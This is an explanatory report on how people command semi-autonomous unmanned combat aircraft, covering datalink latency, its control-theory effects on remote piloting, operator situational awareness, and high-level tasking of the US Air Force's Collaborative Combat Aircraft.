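# Human control of semi-autonomous unmanned combat aircraft: datalink delay, limited situational awareness and high-level tasking

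## How a person commands an unmanned fighter from a distance

An unmanned combat aircraft carries weapons but no crew. A person commands it from a station on the surface or from another aircraft, over a radio or satellite connection called the datalink. How much that person does varies widely. In remote piloting, the operator continuously controls the aircraft's attitude and speed with stick and throttle. In high-level tasking, the operator sends an occasional order such as "patrol here" or "intercept that track", and the aircraft determines how to fly to carry it out. The US Air Force has operated its remotely piloted MQ-9 Reaper since 2007, mostly to watch and strike targets on the ground. It now wants unmanned jets that can fight other aircraft alongside crewed fighters, and it has chosen tasking for these Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA).

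### The path of a command

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, for example, treats the unmanned aircraft, its sensors and weapons, a ground control station, a satellite link and the crews as a single system. The basic crew is a pilot, who also commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. A team near the runway handles take-off and landing over direct radio. A crew in the continental United States then takes over by satellite, because the aircraft is soon beyond line of sight, where distance, terrain or the Earth's curve keeps direct radio from reaching it.

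To turn left, the pilot moves the stick or enters a new heading. The station converts the input into an encrypted message and sends it to the satellite, which relays it to an antenna on the aircraft. A terminal on board decodes the message and passes it to the flight computer, which moves the control surfaces so that the aircraft banks. Onboard sensors register the new attitude, the camera picture tilts, and the data returns through the satellite to the station, which displays it on the pilot's screen. The pilot does not know that the turn has begun until this data appears. *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a textbook chapter from K-State Libraries, uses the usual terms for the two directions, "uplink" for the one that carries commands and "downlink" for the one that carries sensor, payload and flight data.

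People quote the delay in this circuit as either one-way or round-trip latency. One-way latency is the time a message takes to travel in one direction, including processing. Round-trip latency is the time from the operator's input until its effect appears on the operator's display, so it includes the uplink delay, the aircraft's response time and the downlink delay. Confusing the two produces an error of roughly a factor of two.

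Chris Huebner, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspector, commanded more than 100 missions of the Navy's Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone. He described the routine as sending a command up and then waiting for confirmation to come down. His crews also relied on a "heartbeat", a signal between station and aircraft that confirms the link is working. When the link breaks for long enough, a condition called lost link, the aircraft starts its pre-set behaviour for flying without an operator, often a flight to a holding area. A pilot in a cockpit who loses the radio can still fly by hand, but the Flight Safety Foundation pointed out that a remote crew has no such fallback when the technology fails.

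### Three layers of control

Flying a combat aircraft means controlling it at three levels at once, and each level allows a different delay. The lowest level is attitude and speed. If a gust drops one wing, the controls must move within a fraction of a second or the error grows. The middle level is route and manoeuvre, where a late turn towards a waypoint or away from a threat matters within seconds. The highest level is task and target, where decisions about which area to patrol, which aircraft to intercept and whether to attack at all can usually take tens of seconds, sometimes minutes. These are order-of-magnitude figures for a fast jet, and a close dogfight shortens all of them.

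In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) described much the same arrangement as three nested loops, with motion control innermost, navigation around it, and mission and payload management outermost. Their main point was that if an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, so a person who has to hand-fly the aircraft must put that first and divide the remaining attention between route and mission. They attributed numerous crashes of the Predator, the MQ-9's smaller predecessor, to crews who got this priority wrong.

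The lowest layer is demanding because the pilot controls position only indirectly, as Williams (2007) explained for the FAA in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*. In a conventional aircraft, moving the ailerons produces roll acceleration, which builds up into roll rate and then into bank angle. Bank angle, at a given speed, sets the rate of turn, which accumulates into heading, and heading and speed together accumulate into position. Mathematically, four integrations separate the pilot's input from the aircraft's position. At each of them, an input keeps having an effect until the pilot takes it out, so the pilot must keep watching and correcting. If the pilot instead places a waypoint on a map, software does all of this.

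Higher-level commands make the aircraft easier to fly but give the operator fewer options. In Williams's example, an operator who can enter only a target altitude no longer has to manage the climb, but also cannot choose how steep it is. This loss of control is minor for a reconnaissance aircraft (Williams saw no need for aerobatics) but serious for a fighter, unless the software on board can pick the right manoeuvre by itself.

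### Who does what in three aircraft

The MQ-9, the Global Hawk and the CCA divide the layers between person and machine at different heights.

| Layer | MQ-9 | Global Hawk | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude and speed | Pilot with stick and throttle in manual flight, autopilot otherwise | Aircraft | Aircraft |
| Route and manoeuvre | Pilot | Pilot sets waypoints, aircraft flies them | Aircraft, within the task |
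| Task and target | Crew | Crew | Operator |

The MQ-9 is the closest of the three to pure remote piloting. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, described Predators and Reapers as aircraft that pilots fly by stick and rudder from somewhere else, but even in 2007 remote operators rarely flew the long middle of a mission by hand. Williams inventoried 15 unmanned systems, including the Predator B (the manufacturer's name for the MQ-9), and found that all of them could follow waypoints. Where a system let the pilot move the control surfaces directly, crews used this only for take-off and landing, and manufacturers were already automating both.

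A Global Hawk pilot steers with mouse clicks and waypoints instead of a stick. *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (Cantwell, 2021) describes this kind of flying. Cantwell, a former F-16 pilot, was commanding NATO's force of RQ-4D Phoenix aircraft, a Global Hawk derivative, at the time. The aircraft holds its speed, turns, climbs, descends and lands by itself. According to Cantwell, it has no automatic awareness of borders, threats, remaining fuel or its own deteriorating systems, so the pilot has to supply that awareness over the link. Sometimes the pilot must also overrule the automation. For example, the aircraft will break off a landing and climb away if its approach looks poor. That is sensible in clear air but dangerous in icing, so in icing the pilot switches the function off.

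A CCA takes over the middle layer as well. Its flight autonomy software keeps the aircraft stable, follows a route, takes off and lands. Its mission autonomy software turns a task into tactical behaviour and sends flight commands to the flight autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* describes the aircraft as intended to fly themselves with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany. This goes further than engineers once expected. The US National Academies' *Control Technologies*, a chapter from a 2000 study for the Air Force, placed the lower layers on board the aircraft and kept mission management wholly or partly off board. The committee expected mission management to depend mostly on human experience for another two decades. In 2007 Cummings and colleagues likewise thought that automation generally could not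 do the reasoning in the mission loop. CCA mission autonomy does part of that reasoning, but a person still chooses the task.

None of this removes the datalink. It changes what has to cross it, and how often.

### In the loop, on the loop, and "semi-autonomous"

A person is in the loop when the system waits for a human command before each action, and on the loop when the system acts by itself under supervision and the person steps in when needed. Cummings and colleagues made a related distinction for automated decisions. Under management by consent, the computer proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action in time. The veto is of little use if the operator cannot tell in time that it is needed. Cummings and colleagues gave the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in Iraq as an example of management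 by exception. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and the batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

Both terms apply separately to each layer of control, which causes much confusion. Huebner called himself "on the loop" for flying because he sent commands to software that moved the controls. The same person can be on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing. The Air Force has announced this arrangement for its CCAs. According to the defence news site Quwa, the service stated alongside a missile test in July 2026 that only a human operator has the authority to release a weapon.

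"Semi-autonomous" has a similar ambiguity. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* uses the word to mean that CCAs fly themselves under human supervision. In US Defense Department policy, a "semi-autonomous weapon system" is one that engages only targets a human operator has selected, however it flies. A jet that takes off, manoeuvres and lands without help could therefore meet the policy definition, and an aircraft under manual control could carry a weapon that does not meet it.

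### Situational awareness

At any layer of control, the operator's picture of the fight limits how good their orders can be. Human-factors researchers call this picture situational awareness and, following the engineer Mica Endsley, divide it into three levels: perceiving what is around the aircraft, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next.

In a hypothetical case, a fighter pilot is commanding two CCAs when a new radar track appears 40 nautical miles ahead of one of them. Perceiving means noticing the track and reading its height, speed and direction. Understanding means recognising that it is a hostile fighter and has turned towards the CCA. Foreseeing means working out that the two aircraft are closing at 1,000 knots, or about 17 nautical miles a minute, so an order to attack or turn away must go out well within the next minute. If the track is missing or out of date, even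 a skilled pilot will get the later steps wrong.

Distance impairs the first level most directly. Huebner noted that an unmanned crew cannot use all its senses and must read the aircraft's health from status pages. When a warning suggests a leak, nobody can look out of the window to see whether fluid is escaping. He recommended asking at every command where the aircraft should go, where it could go and where it was actually going.

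More data does not always help, because too much of it can make the second level fail. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said on 1 December 2026 that the service risks "drowning people in the data" once it connects everything (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Pilots who try the system may adapt. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, told a panel that they at first wanted every piece of information and control of every small action, then asked for less as they grew comfortable (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). Their comfort is only weak evidence that they need less information, because pilots may stop looking at something either because it is irrelevant or because they trust the machine more than its reliability justifies.

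### The CCA programme in December 2026

Both CCA designs are in production, but neither is in operational service. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42A Vengeance and to Anduril for the FQ-44A Fury. The test aircraft are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, with the Y marking a prototype. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. Trevithick reports an interim goal of at least 500 by 2032, with entry into service around the end of the decade. Singsit (2026) reports in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* that the Air Force took delivery of a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September. Testing continues, and by early December a YFQ-42 had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay. Pilots of the F-22 fighter are due to be the first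 airborne controllers. The number of CCAs each will command is undecided, with past suggestions ranging from three to eight. The Air Force buys the mission autonomy software separately from the airframes. Three companies are competing to supply it, and the Air Force intends to pick a primary provider by summer 2027.

### The kinds of evidence

No CCA is in service, so there is no combat record for judging ways of commanding one, and the evidence that does exist varies in strength. Control theory provides the most exact evidence. Given a delay and a model of the aircraft and pilot, it gives a limit on how tightly the pilot can control the aircraft. That limit is only as accurate as the model, and the theory covers the lower layers of control much better than decisions about targets.

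Simulator experiments are the best source on cause and effect in human performance because researchers can change the delay or the level of automation and hold the rest constant. However, the results may not carry over to real aircraft. The National Academies committee warned that refining a design against a simulation reduces error in the simulation but not necessarily in practice. The experiments are also hard to compare because their operators do different jobs. Cummings and colleagues reviewed studies in which one operator managed twelve cruise missiles, and others suggesting that the limit was about two drones. The missile operators made only mission-level decisions, while the drone operators also had to manage navigation and sensors.

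Flight tests use real aircraft and real datalinks, so a single success is some evidence that a task is possible. It is weak evidence of how often the task would succeed, particularly when the manufacturer or the military service chooses the conditions and announces the result. Accident reports have the opposite bias because they start from failures. Investigators reconstruct what went wrong in detail, often with data nobody else sees, but most of the aircraft involved are Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks that never had to fight a fighter.

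Wargames and the judgement of experienced operators can address questions that no experiment has yet tested, such as who should command CCAs in a large war, but their answers depend heavily on the assumptions used. Written rules establish who may order a weapon release, but whether an operator with delayed and incomplete information can exercise that authority well is an empirical question.

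## What delay does to a control loop

A pilot holding an aircraft's wings level works in a loop, seeing an error, moving the stick and looking at the result. Control theory predicts how much delay such a loop can tolerate, but applying that limit requires a figure for the actual delay, and published figures for unmanned aircraft differ by more than a factor of ten. Satellite altitude and the equipment at each end of the link probably account for most of the difference.

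### A latency budget

The satellite hop is one of several sources of delay between aircraft and pilot. The camera records a change only in its next frame, an encoder has to compress the picture, a terrestrial network carries the signal from the ground antenna to the control station, and the screen shows the result at its next refresh. The camera and screen add no delay to commands sent to the aircraft.

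The radio part of the delay cannot be shorter than the time a signal takes to travel the distance at the speed of light, however good the equipment. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 km, so a signal that goes up to it and down again covers at least 71,572 km. This takes 0.24 s one way and 0.48 s for the round trip. Near the edge of the satellite's coverage the path slants, and the one-way time approaches 0.28 s. A satellite in low orbit, at about 550 km, adds only about 4 milliseconds (ms) one way when it is overhead and 7 or 8 ms when it is low in the sky.

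As an illustration, take a control station that lies 10,000 km of optical fibre away from the ground antenna, a camera that records 30 frames a second and a screen that refreshes 60 times a second:

| Stage, from aircraft to pilot | Geostationary satellite | Low-orbit satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next camera frame | up to 33 ms | up to 33 ms |
| Radio path, shortest case | 239 ms | 4 ms |
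| Optical fibre | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Wait for the next screen refresh | up to 17 ms | up to 17 ms |
| One-way total | up to 339 ms | up to 104 ms |

Sending the command adds 289 ms by geostationary satellite or 54 ms by low-orbit satellite, which brings round-trip latency to about 0.63 s or 0.16 s. These totals leave out the aircraft's response time, as well as encoding, encryption, routing and decoding, which have no fixed minimum and depend on the equipment. In the low-orbit case, the satellite hop accounts for only about 7 ms of the round trip, and nearly all the rest comes from processing and ground routing.

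*Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre) gives a typical one-way latency beyond line of sight of 0.25 to 1.0 s, citing a 2005 Dutch report. The round trip is therefore 0.5 to 2.0 s. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with a geostationary link because it would leave only about 0.01 s for everything except the radio path, so it may describe the path alone. At the upper figure, about three-quarters of the delay arises in equipment and ground networks, where engineers can reduce it. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) uses a much wider range of round-trip delays for unmanned aircraft, from 0.2 to 10 s.

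### Why a late correction makes the error grow

If a gust drops the left wing, the pilot sees the drop late and moves the stick right. The screen doesn't show the response yet, so the pilot adds more. By the time the screen shows level wings, the aircraft has rolled well past level, and the pilot starts correcting the other way, late again. Each swing can be larger than the one before. Pilots and engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation.

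*Improving UAV Handling Qualities Using Time Delay Compensation* (Thurling, 2000), a US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, sets out the mathematics of delay for unmanned aircraft. A pure delay shifts the timing of an oscillating signal without changing its size. The shift, measured as an angle, equals the signal's frequency multiplied by the delay, so a given delay does more harm to quick corrections than to slow ones. If the lag around the loop reaches half a cycle, or 180 degrees, each correction arrives after the error has changed sign and therefore increases it. Thurling's simplest example is a feedback loop with only an amplifier and a delay of 0.1 s. The loop would be stable at any amplification without the delay, but the delay makes it unstable once the amplification exceeds one.

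The crossover model describes a control loop that includes a person. Duane McRuer and other American engineers developed it in the 1960s from measurements of people tracking a target with a stick. Pilots adapt to the aircraft, so pilot and aircraft together behave like one simple system. After a short delay, this system reduces an error at a rate proportional to the error's size. The crossover frequency measures how tightly the pilot controls the aircraft. The pilot's corrections can suppress errors that vary more slowly than this frequency, but are too weak to suppress faster ones.

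The phase margin is the further lag the loop could take at that frequency before it became unstable. The simple system uses up 90 of the available 180 degrees, and delay uses up more:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × crossover frequency × total delay

The frequency is in radians per second, the delay is in seconds, and 57.3 converts radians to degrees. Total delay is the pilot's reaction time plus the round-trip latency of the link. A reasonable value for the reaction time is 0.2 s.

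A crossover frequency of 3 radians per second corresponds to fairly tight control, with a full cycle of correction about every two seconds:

| Round-trip latency | Total delay | Phase margin at 3 rad/s | Crossover frequency that restores a 56° margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 s | 56° | 3.0 rad/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.45 s | 13° | 1.3 rad/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.70 s | −30° | 0.86 rad/s |
| 1.0 s | 1.20 s | −116° | 0.5 rad/s |

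With 0.25 s of added latency the loop is barely stable, and a pilot who reacted about 16 per cent more strongly would set off a growing oscillation. With 0.5 s, close to the minimum for a geostationary link, the stability margin is negative and the pilot must make corrections more slowly or lose control. To restore the original margin, the pilot must work about three and a half times more slowly. That may be acceptable for holding altitude in cruise, but in a dogfight it gives the opponent most of the initiative.

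People do slow down in response to delay, up to a point. Thurling cites simulator work by the engineer Ronald Hess in which delay lowered the crossover frequency, as the model predicts. But Hess's operators also tried to anticipate the aircraft's motion, and as a result a small increase in the strength of their corrections, or gain, raised the crossover frequency a lot and brought oscillation closer. Stress also raises gain. Thurling quotes a pilot in a NASA study with an F-8 fighter, who said of a pilot waiting for the aircraft to react that "if he doesn't get response, his gains skyrocket". Pilots therefore instinctively respond to delay with stronger corrections, when weaker ones would be safer.

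Fighters are also harder to control under delay because they respond quickly. The faster an aircraft rolls, the further it rotates before the pilot sees it move. Thurling derived that a system's sensitivity to delay is proportional to how fast its output changes, and the F-8 researchers observed that large, sluggish aircraft might tolerate delay better than fighters.

### What the handling standards allow

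The U.S. military's *MIL-F-8785C, Military Specification* (1980) put limits on the time between a sudden control input and the aircraft's response. They depend on the quality of handling required:

| Handling quality | Meaning | Longest allowed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Satisfactory for the task | 0.10 s |
| Level 2 | Adequate, with more work or poorer performance | 0.20 s |
| Level 3 | Controllable, but inadequate for the mission | 0.25 s |

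These limits apply to aircraft with a pilot on board, who sees and feels the response as soon as it happens. For a remote pilot, the comparable figure is round-trip latency. The round-trip radio path through a geostationary satellite alone takes almost twice the total delay allowed by the loosest limit. A low-orbit link comes much closer to meeting the limits, but the 0.16 s in the example above exceeds the Level 1 limit even before encoding time is added.

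Such limits have not always been binding. The Department of Defense (1997) cancelled a successor standard, MIL-STD-1797A, and kept its contents as a handbook for guidance only. NASA (2020) recommended changes to a later revision, MIL-STD-1797C. In *Requirements of End-to-End Delays in Remote Control Channel*, Brodņevs and Kutins (2021) found no equivalent requirements for unmanned aircraft under direct control and set out to propose some.

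A remotely piloted aircraft can meet the delay limits set for crewed aircraft. Thurling describes the X-36, a small remotely piloted demonstrator for an agile tailless fighter. Its designers gave it enough bandwidth to keep the combined delay of the datalink and control system within the standard for satisfactory handling. The X-36 is good evidence that remote piloting can suit an agile aircraft when the delay is short, but that evidence does not apply to an operator on another continent.

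### Varying delay and brief outages

The crossover model assumes a constant delay, which a pilot can learn. Thurling's research pilots adapted to the delay they had just flown, and this spoiled the first round of his flight tests. After a run with a long delay, they flew poorly with a short one they had managed before, while pilots who had just practised with a long delay did notably better on the next long one. The test team had to let them fly the shortest delay again between large changes. On a real link, the delay can change without warning. Engineers can keep it constant by holding early messages in a buffer, but then the pilot always flies with close to the worst delay.

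An outage is different because no new commands arrive while it lasts. Availability is the share of time the link works, and continuity is the chance that a working link stays up long enough to carry a complete message. Two links with the same availability can behave very differently. One may drop out for a tenth of a second every few seconds, and the other for a minute every half hour. The minute-long outages will trigger the lost-link behaviour, but the short ones may not, so the pilot has to keep controlling the aircraft despite the interruptions.

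Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025), in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, simulated delay and outages together. Their simulated F-16 could move and rotate in all three dimensions, and it flew through waypoints at about 166 metres per second. An easy course had three waypoints, while a hard one had four and required the tightest turn the aircraft could make. They varied one-way latency between 0 and 0.1 s and availability between 50 and 100 per cent, with more than 1.1 million runs on each course. They recorded the share of runs that reached every waypoint and how long those runs took.

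An automatic controller flew the aircraft instead of a human. Its commands to the engine and control surfaces crossed the simulated link and took effect after twice the one-way latency. During an outage, the controller tried to return the aircraft to straight and level flight. The study's formulas imply short outages. At 95 per cent availability, the link stays up for 20 seconds on average and then fails for about one second, and at 50 per cent it alternates between two seconds up and two seconds down.

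Success fell slowly as latency rose or availability dropped, then very sharply beyond a certain combination of the two. There is no single threshold, because a more reliable link can tolerate more delay, and an easier course can tolerate both more delay and lower availability. On the easy course, the success rate was still high at a one-way latency of 0.08 s when the link was reliable.

On the hard course, the effect of latency was inconsistent. With a perfect link, the aircraft finished at one-way latencies of 0.062 and 0.064 s but failed at 0.063 s, where it circled the last waypoint indefinitely in the tightest turn it could fly. At a slightly different delay, it moved further away and made another attempt. Pang and colleagues call this "latency blockage" and attribute it to a resonance between the delay and the turn. They think the exact values depend on this course and controller, but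 that other systems may also have delays at which a little more latency helps. Tests at only a few delays could miss such a failure.

The study also proposes a combined measure, communicability, which is the probability that the link can carry a message of a given length, with a given latency, starting at a random moment. At 95 per cent availability, raising one-way latency from 0 to 0.1 s changes communicability by only about half a per cent, but it can decide whether the aircraft completes the course. Pang and colleagues therefore plot success separately for each band of latency.

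The automatic controller had trouble at round-trip delays of less than 0.2 s because stabilising an aircraft takes faster corrections than a human makes. A delay of 0.2 s adds 92 degrees of phase lag at 8 radians per second, against 34 degrees at 3 radians per second. The simulation therefore strongly supports keeping the innermost layer of control on board, as the MQ-9's autopilot and the CCA's flight autonomy do. It is weaker evidence of how such aircraft would cope with the same link, and its simplified aerodynamics and fixed waypoints leave out the changing geometry of a fight.

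### Move-and-wait

An operator can avoid the oscillation by not correcting continuously. With move-and-wait, which Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell described in 1963 for remote manipulators, the operator makes a small movement, waits to see the result, and then makes the next. The operator never reacts to an out-of-date picture, so the loop cannot build up an oscillation. However, each wait adds at least the round-trip latency, so a task that needs ten movements takes at least ten seconds longer when that latency is one second.

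Move-and-wait suits a robot arm or a planetary rover, which stays where it is while the operator waits. Pang and colleagues consider it impossible for a remotely piloted aircraft, which keeps flying. In a fight, the opponent keeps flying too. Thirtyacre nevertheless saw fighter pilots in simulated dogfights use a similar strategy, which he calls "dynamic move-and-wait". They repeated a cycle of orienting, deciding and acting until a manoeuvre worked, and only occasionally went back to observing the opponent. This preserved some control of the aircraft but left the pilots less attention for the fight.

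### Predicting one's own aircraft

A predictive display compensates for the delay. The control station records every command it sends, including those whose effects have not yet appeared on the screen. A computer can use a mathematical model of the aircraft to predict those effects and show them immediately. The pilot then steers by the prediction rather than the delayed picture.

Thurling tested this in 1999 with a small twin-engined NASA aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base. Six research pilots sat in a van and followed a moving pitch target drawn over the video from the aircraft's nose camera. Even over a short-range radio, the round trip from stick to screen took about 0.18 s. When Thurling's team held back video frames to raise the total to about 0.37 s, three of the six pilots rated the aircraft as prone to growing oscillations. A ground simulator had suggested a limit of 0.50 to 0.55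 s, so simulators can overstate how much delay is tolerable.

The predictive display moved a pitch marker as soon as the pilot moved the stick. With it, pilots could tolerate twice as much delay, and they reported less work. An error of a third in the assumed extra delay made little significant difference, and errors of 20 per cent in the aerodynamic model had effects too small to matter in operation.

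But the pilots did not track the target any more accurately. The flight data suggested that gusts were a large part of the problem. The computer could calculate the effect of a stick movement, but gusts affected its prediction only through delayed measurements, and the version flown did not use the measured pitch angle to correct itself. When Thurling added that measurement in later simulations, tracking became as good as without the extra delay. The result is promising, but it comes from simulation, and a small aircraft holding pitch at about 40 knots is very different from a fighter in a hard turn.

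A related aid draws guidance for the pilot to follow. Tadema, Theunissen and Koeners (2007) considered this in *Using perspective guidance overlay to improve UAV manual control performance* because manually controlling an unmanned aircraft remained considerably harder than flying a crewed one, even when a display showed the operator how to steer. For air combat, Thirtyacre recommends a prediction of the aircraft's lift vector, the direction in which the wings pull it through a turn. His pilots often knew where they wanted the vector but rolled past that point because of the delay. He also suggests letting the aircraft manage its own airspeed.

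### Predicting an opponent

The lift vector has to point somewhere useful, and in a dogfight that depends on the opponent. Here the station has no record of commands to work from. It can assume that the opponent will continue as before, but if the opponent starts to manoeuvre, the error in the predicted position is

error = ½ × acceleration × delay²

The picture of the opponent is already one downlink delay old when it appears, and the pilot's response needs an uplink delay to take effect, so round-trip latency is again the relevant figure. The pilot's reaction time adds to this delay. If an opponent flying straight begins a 7 g turn, an acceleration of about 69 metres per second squared, a prediction that assumes straight flight is wrong by about 9 m after 0.5 s, 34 m after 1 s and 137 m after 2 s. For comparison, an F-16 is about 15 m long. A display that assumes a steady turn is more accurate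 while the turn lasts, but if the opponent reverses the turn, the error can approach twice these values, reduced somewhat by the time the opponent takes to roll from one side to the other.

The effect of this error depends on range. At 500 m, an error of 34 m is about 4 degrees, easily enough to spoil a gun shot. At 20 km, the same error is about a tenth of a degree, and a missile with its own seeker can correct for it. Delay is a much greater handicap in a close turning fight than in a long-range engagement, where it matters more whether the operator has understood what the opponent is trying to do.

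Better calculation can show how long an aircraft may safely wait for its pilot, though it cannot remove the uncertainty. Tabassum and Bai calculated waiting times for avoiding a collision with another aircraft. In their model, the intruder may change its speed, heading or climb at random every second, with fixed probabilities. An algorithm compares the risk of waiting with that of evading immediately and produces a map of waiting times for each relative position and motion. If the pilot's command arrives in time, the onboard system tries to carry out the manoeuvre the pilot intended, adjusted to the current situation. Otherwise it evades by itself. In 10,000 simulated encounters, this arrangement made about 16 per cent more use of pilot commands than an onboard system alone, without causing any near mid-air collisions. But a hostile pilot would choose the manoeuvre hardest to counter, so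 waiting times calculated for random behaviour would probably be too long for combat.

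## How high-level tasking works, and why it tolerates delay

With high-level tasking, onboard software makes the fast corrections that datalink delay would disrupt, and the operator sends orders that remain valid for longer. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) in flight for the first time. The pilot sent "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

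### One order, step by step

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a CCA to patrol an area 60 nautical miles ahead for 20 minutes. The pilot opens a map on a tablet, selects a patrol, marks the area, and sets the heights and an end time. Pilots have already sent such orders in tests. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes an F-22 pilot using a tablet to order an MQ-20, an older unmanned jet that stands in for a CCA, to manoeuvre, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage a simulated threat. Orders can also come from a ground console. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports that a person on the ground sent commands to the YFQ-42A for more than four hours when it first flew with mission autonomy from Collins Aerospace.

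The tablet turns the order into a short message. The task type, area corners, heights and times might fit into 200 bytes, while one second of video at 3 megabits per second takes 375,000 bytes. A short message gets through a poor link more easily, and the tablet can resend it if no reply comes. An order such as "Patrol this area until 14:20" has the same effect if it arrives more than once, whereas a repeated stick movement would roll the aircraft further.

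The onboard mission autonomy software checks whether the aircraft is able and allowed to carry out the order. Suppose the aircraft has fuel for 45 minutes. The flight takes 8 minutes each way at 450 knots, and the fuel reserve is 15 minutes, which leaves 14 minutes for patrolling. The software should therefore reject the 20-minute patrol or offer a shorter one. It also checks the order against airspace boundaries and standing limits, such as a minimum height or a rule against chasing intruders out of the area.

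The mission autonomy software then plans the manoeuvre. Shield AI says its mission autonomy software, Hivemind, can reroute a YFQ-44 around no-fly zones. Skyborg, an Air Force research programme, tested a simpler version of this step in flight in 2021. Eglin Air Force Base's *Autonomous aircraft 'brain' completes first flights* describes how Skyborg's software took basic commands from ground controllers and chose the flight path and throttle settings to comply with them. In a CCA, flight autonomy then carries out the plan by controlling the engine and control surfaces.

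Finally, the aircraft sends its status back over the link. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit working out how to use CCAs, described this exchange at an Air & Space Forces Association panel as a check on whether the aircraft is doing what the pilot commanded (*Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). An acknowledgement that the message arrived could reach the pilot within a second or so, but the pilot has to wait about eight minutes to see the aircraft patrolling in the right place.

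### The standard between mission and flight software

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a US government-owned standard for connecting mission autonomy to an aircraft. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer builds the flight autonomy and integrates it with the mission autonomy, which another company can build. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* says that the standard covers interfaces and reference code, and that companies writing mission software get a development kit.

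The Air Force wanted the standard mainly so that it could change software suppliers without changing aircraft. By February 2026, Collins and Shield AI were using it in flight-test programmes, each on a different manufacturer's jet, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026). Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the government's page on the standard, promises swaps between aircraft in hours. But a Shield AI manager, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, said that integrating its software with a new aircraft takes weeks.

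An aircraft carrying two mission autonomy products can switch between them in flight. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026) describes a February flight in which flight autonomy took a YFQ-44A to its test airspace, Hivemind flew a series of test tasks, and Anduril's own mission autonomy then took over and flew the same series.

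This design helps an operator with a slow link because everything below the interface works without the link. Flight software can also stay the same when mission software changes. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, which announced the standard's open publication, says mission software can be updated "without impacting airworthiness". The 2025 slides claim only that the impact is minimised, which is easier to defend because mission autonomy decides where the aircraft goes, and a faulty update could steer a stable aircraft into someone else's airspace.

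Two products with a common interface may still behave differently. Jensen said that the competing systems are not equal and that each has its own strengths. Given the same patrol order, one might turn back at the edge of the area, while another would continue its pursuit.

### Delay and the life of an order

The argument for tasking over a slow link comes down to a ratio:

relative delay = round-trip latency ÷ time the order stays valid

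An order stays valid until the situation has changed so much that the operator would give a different one.

In *Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena*, Dougherty, Hill and Moore (2002) simulated an operator using a satellite link to point a drone's laser at a vehicle on the ground. The average miss grew with both the latency and the vehicle's speed. In the simplest case, the miss equals the latency multiplied by the speed, so a target's position stays valid for the tolerable miss divided by the speed. If a 5 m miss is tolerable, the position of a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second stays valid for a third of a second. A parked vehicle's position stays valid until the vehicle moves. The paper also reproduces a notional chart from the US Naval Studies Board in which the acceptable age of targeting data ranges from milliseconds to days, depending on the target.

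The same reasoning works for orders to an aircraft. Take a round-trip latency of 1 s:

| Order | Stays valid for about | Relative delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a roll | 0.3 s | 3 | Ruinous |
| Turn to intercept a target 40 nautical miles away | 26 s | 0.04 | Minor |
| Turn to intercept a target 5 nautical miles away | 3 s | 0.3 | Serious |
| Patrol an area for 20 minutes | 1,200 s | 0.001 | Negligible |

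A fighter rolling at 100 degrees a second turns through 30 degrees in 0.3 seconds, so a pilot's correction that arrives that late is out of date. An intercept order can tolerate more delay at long range. If a target 40 nautical miles away starts moving across the aircraft's nose at 250 metres per second, its bearing changes by about 0.2 degrees a second. If a heading within 5 degrees is good enough, the ordered heading stays usable for about 25 seconds. At 5 nautical miles the bearing changes eight times as fast and the heading is usable for only about 3 seconds, so an order that tolerated delay at long range no longer does.

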